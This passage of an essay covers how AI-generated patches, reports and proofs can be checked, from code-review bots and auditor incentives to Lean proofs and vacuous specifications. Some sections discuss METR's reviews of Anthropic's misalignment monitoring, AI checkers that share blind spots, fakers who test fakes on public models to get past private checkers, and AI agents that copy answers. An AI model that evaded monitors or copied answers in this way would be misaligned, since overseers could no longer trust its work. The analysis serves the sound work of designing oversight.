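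Agent-written patches do much better when a person chooses to submit them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code across 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged ones needed no further changes. These developers could discard bad attempts before anyone saw them, and some probably worked on the projects already, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The difference gives some support to LLVM's rule, because it suggests people who look at an agent's work first can spare maintainers many of the failures.

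### What AI reviewers catch and miss

If AI increases the number of patches, projects may want AI to review them too. Curl already uses several review bots alongside its human reviewers. In a post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg writes that human reviews are much better overall and help keep changes in line with the project's design. But he says that after the humans have run out of objections to a complicated change, the bots can often find another problem or two, and most of these are worth fixing.

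*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned problems that human reviewers had raised in real pull requests into tests of whether an AI reviewer's comments would lead to a fix. Four review tools, including Claude Code and Codex, together solved only about 40% of the tasks. The tools often commented on different aspects of a change than the human reviewers did. The benchmark counts only problems that humans raised, so the tools get no credit for finding real problems that the humans missed.

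When Amro and Alalfi (2025) gave GitHub Copilot's review feature code with known vulnerabilities, it mostly commented on style and spelling. It frequently overlooked serious flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. Newer tools seem much better. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its Code Review tool found problems in 84% of its own large pull requests, those with more than 1,000 changed lines, and that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests that the tool raises few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many bugs the tool missed. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, which is little for a company but a lot for a volunteer who receives ten patches a day.

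Good comments can also slow a project down. *Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan et al., 2025) studied an AI reviewer at the electronics company Beko. Developers resolved 73.8% of its comments, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Some of the extra time presumably went into improving the code.

Maintainers would have less work if contributors ran the AI review before submitting and fixed the problems it found. But a dishonest contributor could use the same review to test whether it would detect a malicious patch, so a project that relies on AI review for security also needs a check that contributors cannot run in advance.

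### Where the work accumulates

Finding flaws has become far cheaper than dealing with them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security software company. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, before any fixes. The company has an interest in making scans look wasteful, but even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

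Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% of the flaws therefore had a recorded fix. Some of the others were probably recent, and many may turn out to be minor, as most of the findings at curl did. But somebody has to read each report to find out, and the typical open-source project has a single maintainer.

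Curl handles such reports unusually quickly. The team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in Anthropic's November batch within two weeks. But when another 25 findings arrived in early December, Stenberg put them off until after the next release. He has suggested that curl may reconsider taking part if the scanner keeps producing such trivial findings.

Stenberg's experience with Aisle, a company that uses its own AI tools to search for flaws, has been much better. Aisle's findings led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than those of any other group or person. Stenberg credits the skilled people behind the reports, and Aisle's employees have also written several dozen changes to curl's code. Anthropic's scanner often proposes patches too, but someone at curl still had to work out the fix for most of its findings.

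## Independent certifiers: payment, access and shared errors

Maintainers, referees and judges rarely have time to examine everything that reaches them. An independent certifier can examine an output once for many recipients. It can also employ specialists that few recipients could afford, such as people who can tell whether an attacker could exploit a flaw.

A certifier also has a reputation to lose. Suppose it expects to earn 200,000 from future business, and a producer offers it 500 to approve a fake. If there is a 1% chance that someone exposes the deal and the certifier loses this business, the expected loss is 2,000, so the certifier should refuse.

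Independent certification works only if customers stop using a certifier that approves fakes. When producers choose and pay the certifier, some may instead look for one that will approve fakes. An honest certifier can also fail, because the producer shows it only favourable evidence or because it relies on an AI model that makes the same mistakes as the one it is checking.

### How little a certificate may reveal

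Producers pay for many certificates, including those from the authorities on C2PA's trust list. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that learns what sellers know about their goods and chooses how much to tell buyers. In some markets, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard.

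Suppose the four sellers from the earlier disclosure example, with goods worth 100, 70, 40 and 10, cannot prove what their goods are worth. A certifier offers all of them the same certificate. If buyers assume that a seller without one has the worst goods, they will pay 10 for uncertified goods and the average, 55, for certified ones. Each seller will then pay up to 45 for the certificate, and the certifier can collect 180. Buyers learn nothing, because every seller has the same certificate. Each seller keeps only 10 after paying the fee, whereas without a certifier buyers would have paid each of them 55.

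If the certifier published exact values instead, it could earn at most 90. At a fee of 45, for example, only the sellers with goods worth 100 and 70 would pay. The certificate does have a low minimum standard, because the certifier has a reason to turn away a fifth seller whose goods are harmful. Certifying those goods would lower the price buyers pay for all certified goods.

Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. For example, a rival that published exact values for a fee of 20 would leave the best seller with 80 instead of 10. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, also let the seller choose the product's quality. A certifier then raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers could see it for themselves.

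Certifiers may have reasons other than profiting from ignorance to issue pass/fail certificates. *Coarse Grades* points out that Underwriters Laboratory, which tests product safety, typically keeps exact results confidential, whereas the US government's compulsory EnergyGuide label gives a product's exact energy use. If a voluntary scheme published exact scores, producers who expected a mediocre score might stay away. But recipients need to know the minimum standard. For example, a maintainer who receives a bug report marked "independently verified" should find out whether the certifier triggered the bug through the program's public interface or only ran the reporter's demonstration.

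### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Lizzeri's model assumes that a certifier follows the disclosure rule it has chosen, though that rule may reveal very little. Real certifiers can lie, and competition may then make things worse, because producers can choose the most lenient one. The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), for which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how factories in the Indian state of Gujarat obtained environmental audits.

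Gujarat has required yearly audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. The regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

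The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost of doing the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
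4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do so. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than differences in the auditors' honesty. Average pollution at the plants with the new rules also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report.

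Checking one reading in five may have been enough because each auditor took many readings. If an auditor falsifies one reading at each of ten plants, the probability that the colleges repeat at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but several in the same direction would be hard to explain that way. A producer who sends only one output, a fake, faces only a 20% chance of a check.

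The experiment cannot separate the effects of the changes, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor. The better audits also cost more. The new fee was nearly double what plants had been paying, excluding the cost of back-checks.

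Software projects could copy much of this arrangement. Companies that wanted certificates for their AI-generated bug reports could pay into a common fund, the projects could assign the certifiers, and a second team could rerun a random fifth of the approved reports. Economics journals already avoid part of the problem because a data editor works for the journal, so authors cannot choose a more lenient one. Photographs of news events such as riots are harder to back-check because the event is over, whereas a factory's waste water can be measured again ten days later.

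### What the producer lets a certifier see

Paying a certifier independently does not help much if the producer controls the evidence. Suppose a company has 100 logs of its AI agents at work, 10 of which record serious failures. A certifier who picks 20 logs at random has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the company picks the 20, it can choose them all from the 90 clean logs. The certifier does the same amount of work and truthfully reports that it found no failures.

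AI companies' claims about the safety of their models raise this problem. Outsiders can test a released model, but they usually can't see how it behaved inside the company or how well the company monitored it. METR, the research group that asked maintainers to review AI patches, also reviews these safety claims. Its access to Anthropic changed considerably during autumn 2026.

| METR's work | Evidence METR used | Anthropic's control over publication |
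|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus METR's own tests | Could review and edit the summary |
| Review of misalignment risks, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| Review of automated research, 5 November | Private risk report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

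METR (2026) did the September evaluation under an unpaid agreement, so Anthropic had no fee to withhold. An unpaid evaluator may still hesitate to offend the company if it hopes to be invited back. Anthropic also supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

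The October review shows how much access can matter, even for a very skilled reader. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

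Jurkovic and colleagues still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because they had only Anthropic's report, they could not look for failures that it had missed or left out.

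On 15 October Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with METR for later reviews. Akinai's *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic also gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis.

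For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers with a conclusion they can't check. METR at least had the right to list the important evidence it could not discuss.

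METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up of its research from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below twofold, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.2 times.

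This difference affected METR's verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment is voluntary, and the companies will hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so some auditors may start work before they have standards to judge those controls against. The arrangement would be much stronger if the auditors could choose which records to inspect and if someone else repeated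 a sample of their work.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

Certifiers with thousands of outputs to check will often use AI models. If a similar model wrote the output, the checker may overlook the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

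Kim and colleagues found that models that shared a developer or a basic design were more likely to make the same mistakes, so a certifier can gain something by using another company's model. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed, so the choice of company may help less as models improve. The study predates the current models, whose errors could be more or less correlated.

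An AI checker can also overrate a model similar to itself. Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Such a judge may approve a weak answer because it would have made the same argument.

A short calculation shows how much the overlap can cost. Suppose two AI checks each miss 10% of fakes. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the two checks always miss the same fakes, the probability that both miss a fake is

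0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

| Correlation (ρ) | Fakes out of 1,000 that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | about 33 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

One check lets through 100 of the 1,000 fakes. A second check would catch 90 of those if its errors were independent of the first's, but only 45 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The 60% figure from Kim and colleagues can't be used as this correlation, because it measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question.

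In this example, a less accurate checker with different weaknesses is more useful than a second AI check. Suppose a person misses 30% of fakes, three times as many as the AI, but independently of it. Only 30 of the 1,000 fakes would pass both the AI and the person, compared with 55 for two AI checks with a correlation of 0.5. Curl seems to get a similar benefit when its review bots find problems that its human reviewers missed.

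Deliberate fakers gain even more from the overlap. A certifier might keep its model private so that nobody can test fakes against it. If its misses were unrelated to those of public models, a fake that had fooled a public model would pass the private one only 10% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, it would pass 55% of the time, so a faker can prepare quite well by testing fakes on a public model.

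Certifiers can reduce shared errors by giving the checker evidence that the first model did not produce. For example, they could have it run the code on a clean copy of the program or obtain the data directly from the organisation that collected them. They should also hide the original answer until the checker has worked out its own, because the AI agents tested by Alizadeh and colleagues sometimes copied answers.

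### A tutor who checked for the whole course

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) reports a rare test, at King's College London, of AI output that a person had checked on behalf of many recipients. The study examined a compulsory first-year economics course split into microeconomics and macroeconomics. In 2024/25, the macroeconomics lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to turn the slides, readings and assessment guidance into podcasts, question-and-answer lists and study guides. A graduate teaching assistant checked everything against the source documents and corrected vague or unsuitable passages before students received it. The label on the materials said that AI had generated them and named the teaching assistant as the person who had verified them.

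The microeconomics half had no such materials, and neither half had them the previous year, so Dang and Nguyen could compare how marks changed in each half. Marks out of 50 rose by 0.73 in macroeconomics and fell by 1.61 in microeconomics, a difference of 2.34 marks in favour of the half with the checked materials. The students may have just avoided a decline rather than learned more than the previous year's students.

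About three-quarters of the average gain came from students in the bottom fifth of marks, while marks in the upper part of the distribution hardly changed. Dang and Nguyen think that weaker students benefit most from someone else's checking because they have the least knowledge to help them catch an AI's mistakes. The same might be true of other recipients without expertise, such as people who represent themselves in court.

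By the assistant's own estimate, producing and verifying each week's materials took about half an hour, most of it spent on checking, or 2.5 hours over five weeks. At that rate, the 85 students would have spent more than 200 hours in total if each had done the same work.

The evidence has other limits. It comes from only two cohorts of 85 students, and excluding the five lowest macroeconomics scorers from the earlier year reduces the average gain to 1.56 marks, which is no longer statistically significant. The fall in the share of students scoring below 30 is much more robust. Students may also have moved revision time from microeconomics to macroeconomics because the macroeconomics materials were better.

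Most importantly for certification, nobody received the same AI materials unchecked. The gain could therefore have come mostly from having podcasts and practice questions, and little from the checking. To separate the two effects, a university could give checked versions to some randomly chosen groups and unchecked versions to others.

The teaching assistant was not an independent certifier either. She taught tutorials in both halves of the course and worked with the lecturer who had generated the materials. Students seem to have trusted the label because they knew her. One told the researchers, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA." An outside checker might have been more willing to criticise the materials, but students might have paid less attention to an unfamiliar name.

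That trust could continue even if the checking became less careful. The label would look the same if the course produced ten times as much AI material and she had no more time to check it. Dang and Nguyen recommend keeping a log of what the checker examined and changed. A tutor from another course could also recheck one randomly chosen week in five, which would add about half an hour to the 2.5 hours.

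## Proofs that a machine can check

The economics students trusted the course materials because they knew the tutor who had checked them. For mathematics and some claims about software, a recipient doesn't need a trusted person to do the checking. The producer writes out an argument in which every step follows fixed rules, and the recipient runs a small program that checks each step.

A proof that a machine can check is useful because an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a producer claims that 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. A recipient who tried prime numbers in order would go through 22 that don't work before reaching 83. If the producer states that the numbers are 83 and 97, the recipient only has to multiply them. The same is true of a bug report that includes a crashing input. Finding that input may take weeks, but running the program on it takes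 seconds. Showing that no input crashes the program is harder, because no single example can prove it.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write proofs. In Lean, the claim about 8,051 looks like this:

```
theorem product : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide⟩
```

The part before `:=` states that there are two whole numbers, a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. The part after it is the proof, which supplies 83 and 97. `by decide` has Lean prove the rest by calculation. Lean translates this into a more detailed proof that uses only a few basic rules. Its kernel, a small program, then checks that every step follows the rules and that the steps prove exactly this statement. If someone changes 97 to 98, the product becomes 8,134 and Lean rejects the proof.

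A short proof can also cover infinitely many cases. Take the claim that the whole numbers from 0 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. The kernel checks the formula for n = 0. It then checks that if the formula is right for some n, adding the next number makes it right for n + 1:

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2.

Together these cover every n, whereas a million tests would still leave infinitely many numbers untested.

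A presentation from Lean (2026) describes a larger example, in which a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The system then proved that compressing data with the program and decompressing the result returns the original data, as long as the data fit within a chosen maximum size. The proven statement takes only a few lines, but it doesn't guarantee that compression makes anything smaller. A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it.

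### Why the prover's honesty does not matter

A checker is complete if an honest producer with a true claim can always supply a proof that it accepts. It is sound if nobody can get it to accept a proof of a false claim, such as a claim that a fake output is genuine.

Some true statements cannot be proved in Lean. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that this holds for any consistent system of its kind that covers basic arithmetic. A more common problem is that a proof exists but nobody has found it. A recipient should therefore not treat a missing proof as a sign that a claim is false.

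Soundness doesn't depend on the producer, because the kernel examines only the steps of the proof. A dishonest producer can beat an imperfect check by trying until something passes, but a sound checker rejects every attempt to prove a false statement, so repeated attempts don't help. The chance of catching a fake, x, is 1, and faking gains nothing even for someone who has a disposable account and can forge with almost no effort or money.

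Repeated attempts do help an honest producer. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because hallucinations don't matter when a checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. Claude needed several tries to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof took 11 days and is 13 million lines long. According to Anthropic, some early attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from those attempts.

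A reader doesn't need to know which lines came from the confused agents, because the kernel checks every line. The statement itself fits on one line, and Anthropic compared it with a version already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

More capable AI makes it easier to prove true statements, but it still can't prove false ones. Tailored cover letters on Freelancer.com had no such protection.

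### From proof-carrying code to 123 libraries

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which software suppliers attach proofs to their programs. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only the data it receives. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's machine works out from the program what the proof must establish, checks the proof, and runs the program only if the proof passes.

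Suppose the program reads byte k of an n-byte message, with the bytes numbered from 0. The recipient's machine will require a proof that k is at least 0 and less than n whenever the program reaches that instruction. This is easy to prove if the program tests k first. If the program can reach the instruction with k equal to n, the claim is false and the supplier cannot prove it.

The recipient doesn't need to know who the supplier is. If someone alters the program on the way, the proof will fail unless the altered program is still safe. A digital signature identifies the supplier but doesn't show that the program is safe.

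For a long time, few suppliers could afford such proofs for large programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work on CompCert, a proven C compiler, at about three person-years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for software from 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Random testing covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take some 38 billion years. Claude instead had to prove that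 no permitted input causes a crash.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the result:

| The proofs cover | They do not cover |
|---|---|
| 239 fuzz-test entry points | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Single-threaded programs with all their code in one file | Several threads at once, or code that the program loads as it runs |
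| Compiled code for RISC-V processors, a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory | Other kinds of processor, faulty hardware, or mistakes in the model |
| A normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong answers that the test does not look for |

The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. The kernel of Rocq, another proof system, checked the proofs, which were too long for any maintainer to read. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the libexpat library that could make a program write past the end of its memory buffer.

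A proof about a repaired library doesn't protect people who still run the old version. Anthropic is publishing only some of the material, including the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited others to verify it. Recipients can rerun the check for those programs without trusting Anthropic, but for the rest they still have to take Anthropic's word that the kernel accepted the proof.

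### A 70-page proof and the lines a reader has to read

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic posted a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979 about how many additions and multiplications a formula needs. For a table of four numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can compute the determinant of a large table quickly, but the theorem implies that, for ordinary numbers, no similarly fast method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent.

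Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced a Lean version of about 73,000 lines in 324 files. Less than four hours later, OpenAI posted its own proof, with about 440,000 lines of Lean. Anyone with a computer could check either Lean proof that day, before a mathematician had read the paper.

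The reader still has to look at the theorem and the definitions it uses. If the Lean file had defined VP to contain only constants, VP ≠ VNP would be true but trivial. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Lean confirms every step, but people have to check whether the theorem in the code is the one in the paper, with the same definitions and no missing premises. Since both companies wrote their own versions, someone could also try to prove in Lean that the two statements are equivalent. This would expose a mistake that only one company had made, but not one they shared.

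Producers can make this reading much easier. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs, it listed the twelve main statements, along with the file that contains each one and the axioms each uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader checking the translation can read those twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

The formal statement of a result also matters more than the announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI's published result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was narrower than the company had first suggested.

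### A true proof of the wrong thing

A specification is a formal description of what a program should do. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a program that is supposed to find the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the result be 0 or more. The program always returns 0, which satisfies the specification, so the verifier correctly accepts the proof even though the program returns 0 instead of 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

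It takes more than one condition to rule out the wrong answers:

| Specification | A wrong answer it allows for 5, 3, 7 |
|---|---|
| The result is 0 or more | 0 |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | 1,000 |
| The result is in the list | 3 |
| The result is in the list and at least as large as every number in it | None |

Even the last specification can't be met for an empty list, which has no largest number. The programmer has to add the assumption that the list isn't empty, and whoever uses the program has to make sure it isn't.

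Vempaty and colleagues also tested how often a proof leaves out what the program was supposed to do. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier method of generating code in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a set of simple programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal condition on their results, so the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to the separate specification. A few others had their own conditions, which may have been good.

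In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every verified program had to refer to its specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications probably caused many of these failures, though mistakes in the tests or the surrounding software could also have caused them.

A recipient can test a specification before relying on it by giving it some wrong answers. A specification for finding the largest number in a list is too weak if it accepts 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, however good the proof is. Anthropic and Theorem ran a related test on an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that Claude wrote for part of the Python language. Claude proved that the interpreter matched a formal description of Python. OpenNET reports that they also compared the interpreter with the standard version of Python on more than 1.7 million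 random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases.

An assumption can hide a problem even when the specification is good. SP1 Hypercube, made by the company Succinct, produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. In 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 of its instructions in Lean. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a fault in one of them, an instruction that makes a program jump to another address. The instruction should add two numbers and set the lowest binary digit of the sum to zero, so if the sum is 1,001, the program should jump to 1,000. SP1 skipped the second step and rejected 1,001 because it is not a multiple of four.

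The Lean theorem for this instruction applied only when the sum was already a multiple of four, so it was true but did not cover the faulty case. The project also aimed to prove only soundness, meaning that SP1 accepts no incorrect step. The fault made SP1 reject a correct step, which is a failure of completeness. Ordinary tests found the fault. Gunton thinks the practical effect may be small, because compilers almost never produce such a jump.

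Reading specifications is now a large part of the work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing and auditing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than producing the proofs. Most of the time went into revising Claude's definitions until a person could read them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) also says that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company and would have an interest in saying so, but the failures of Vempaty and colleagues' programs support their claim.

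### Added axioms and faulty checkers

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and a producer can add more. A false axiom makes the whole proof worthless. If a producer adds the axiom 0 = 1, for example, they can multiply both sides by any number and prove that every number is 0.

The recipient can ask Lean for a list of the axioms behind a theorem. This list matters for projects such as Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean*, which advertises a machine-verified proof of P ≠ NP, still an open problem in November 2026. The project adds two axioms, which it describes as classical results with published proofs. Lean has confirmed at most that the conclusion holds if both axioms are true as written. *P vs NP* (2026), another Lean project, discloses its gap more openly by labeling the missing premise "UNPROVED".

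Some added axioms are reasonable. The SP1 proofs include one because a calculation was too long for Lean to finish, and Gunton explains why its result should be correct. But a recipient still has to judge whether that explanation is good enough, and the proof was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

The checker may also have bugs. Its kernel is small so that people can examine it closely, and several groups have written independent kernels in different programming languages. A false proof that exploits a mistake in one kernel would probably fail in the others. This is safer than asking two similar AI models to review the same argument, because independent kernels are much less likely to share a mistake.

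Bugs outside Lean's kernel can also mislead a recipient. The part of Lean that translates readable statements for the kernel could change a statement's meaning, and the kernel would then accept a valid proof of something nobody meant to prove. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) warns that many new users don't know the pitfalls of trusting an AI-written proof just because Lean accepts the file, and recommends keeping the theorem statements in separate files and using two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, to confirm that the AI proved those exact statements. If the recipient writes these files, the producer can't quietly replace a hard theorem with an easy one.

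### Proving which model produced an output

A company may want to prove that a particular AI model wrote an answer, for example because a customer paid for an expensive model and suspects that the company used a cheaper one. If the customer had the model, they could run it again and compare the answers. But companies usually keep their best models secret, so the customer would need a cryptographic proof instead.

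The model's developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The producer runs the model and expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations linking the weights and the prompt to the output. The producer then creates a short proof that the equations hold for weights with the published hash. The customer's software checks this proof against the hash, the prompt and the output. If it is a zero-knowledge proof, the customer learns nothing else about the weights.

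In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method for doing such a check with less work than the original calculation. Much of an AI model's computation consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. Suppose the producer claims that A × B = C. The recipient picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. That takes about three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the check misses the mistake at most half the time. After 20 checks with different random columns, the chance of accepting a wrong C is less than one in a million, and the recipient has done about 6% of the original work.

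The recipient must choose the random columns after the producer has fixed C, because a producer who knew them in advance could adjust C to pass. Cryptographic proofs use more elaborate random checks, and usually derive the random choices from a hash of what the producer has already fixed, so the two sides don't need to exchange messages. Their soundness depends on cryptographic assumptions, and they have a tiny probability of error due to chance, which Lean's kernel does not have.

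These proofs shift most of the work from the recipient to the producer, who has to do far more computation than running the model requires, while the recipient's check stays short. The extra work grows with the size of the model, so the method is easier to justify for a small model that makes an important decision than for a large chatbot that answers millions of questions a day.

Even a perfect proof of this kind establishes only the output's origin. A producer could ask the model to invent a table of 5,000 voters and then correctly prove that the model wrote it. The producer could also run the model 1,000 times and submit only the most favourable answer, with a valid proof for it. The proof also can't show that the model was any good. A researcher writing for zkSecurity warns of a similar problem with ordinary software, where a recipient may accept a valid proof that a buggy program ran.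 The researcher proposes having AI agents write the program together with a Lean proof that it is correct.

A correctness proof for an AI's bug report or research paper would need a formal description of a good report or paper, and nobody has one. But a certifier could use a proof of origin to show that it had run its AI reviewer on every file it approved. This would stop it from selling certificates without running the reviewer, but customers would still have to decide whether to trust the reviewer's judgement.

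### Why experiments and photographs do not fit

A mathematical theorem concerns only objects that its definitions describe completely. A compiled program is nearly as well suited to proof, because the recipient has the same file that the proof is about and needs extra assumptions only about the machine that will run it. An experimental result or a photograph, however, is a claim about something that happened outside the file.

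In the earlier example of the researcher who reports that text messages raise voter turnout by three percentage points, Lean could check that 43% of the people listed as receiving a message voted, that 40% of the others did, and that the difference is three points. To reach a conclusion about real voters, the researcher would have to add an axiom that each row describes a real person. A fabricator could add the same axiom to an invented table, and Lean would accept both proofs.

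A photograph of a flooded bridge has the same problem, because a proof that the bridge was flooded would need the premise that the camera was not pointing at a screen. No calculation on the file can establish that. To find out, an editor has to look at other evidence, such as river gauge readings, or ring someone who lives near the bridge.

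## When the AI system itself produces false evidence

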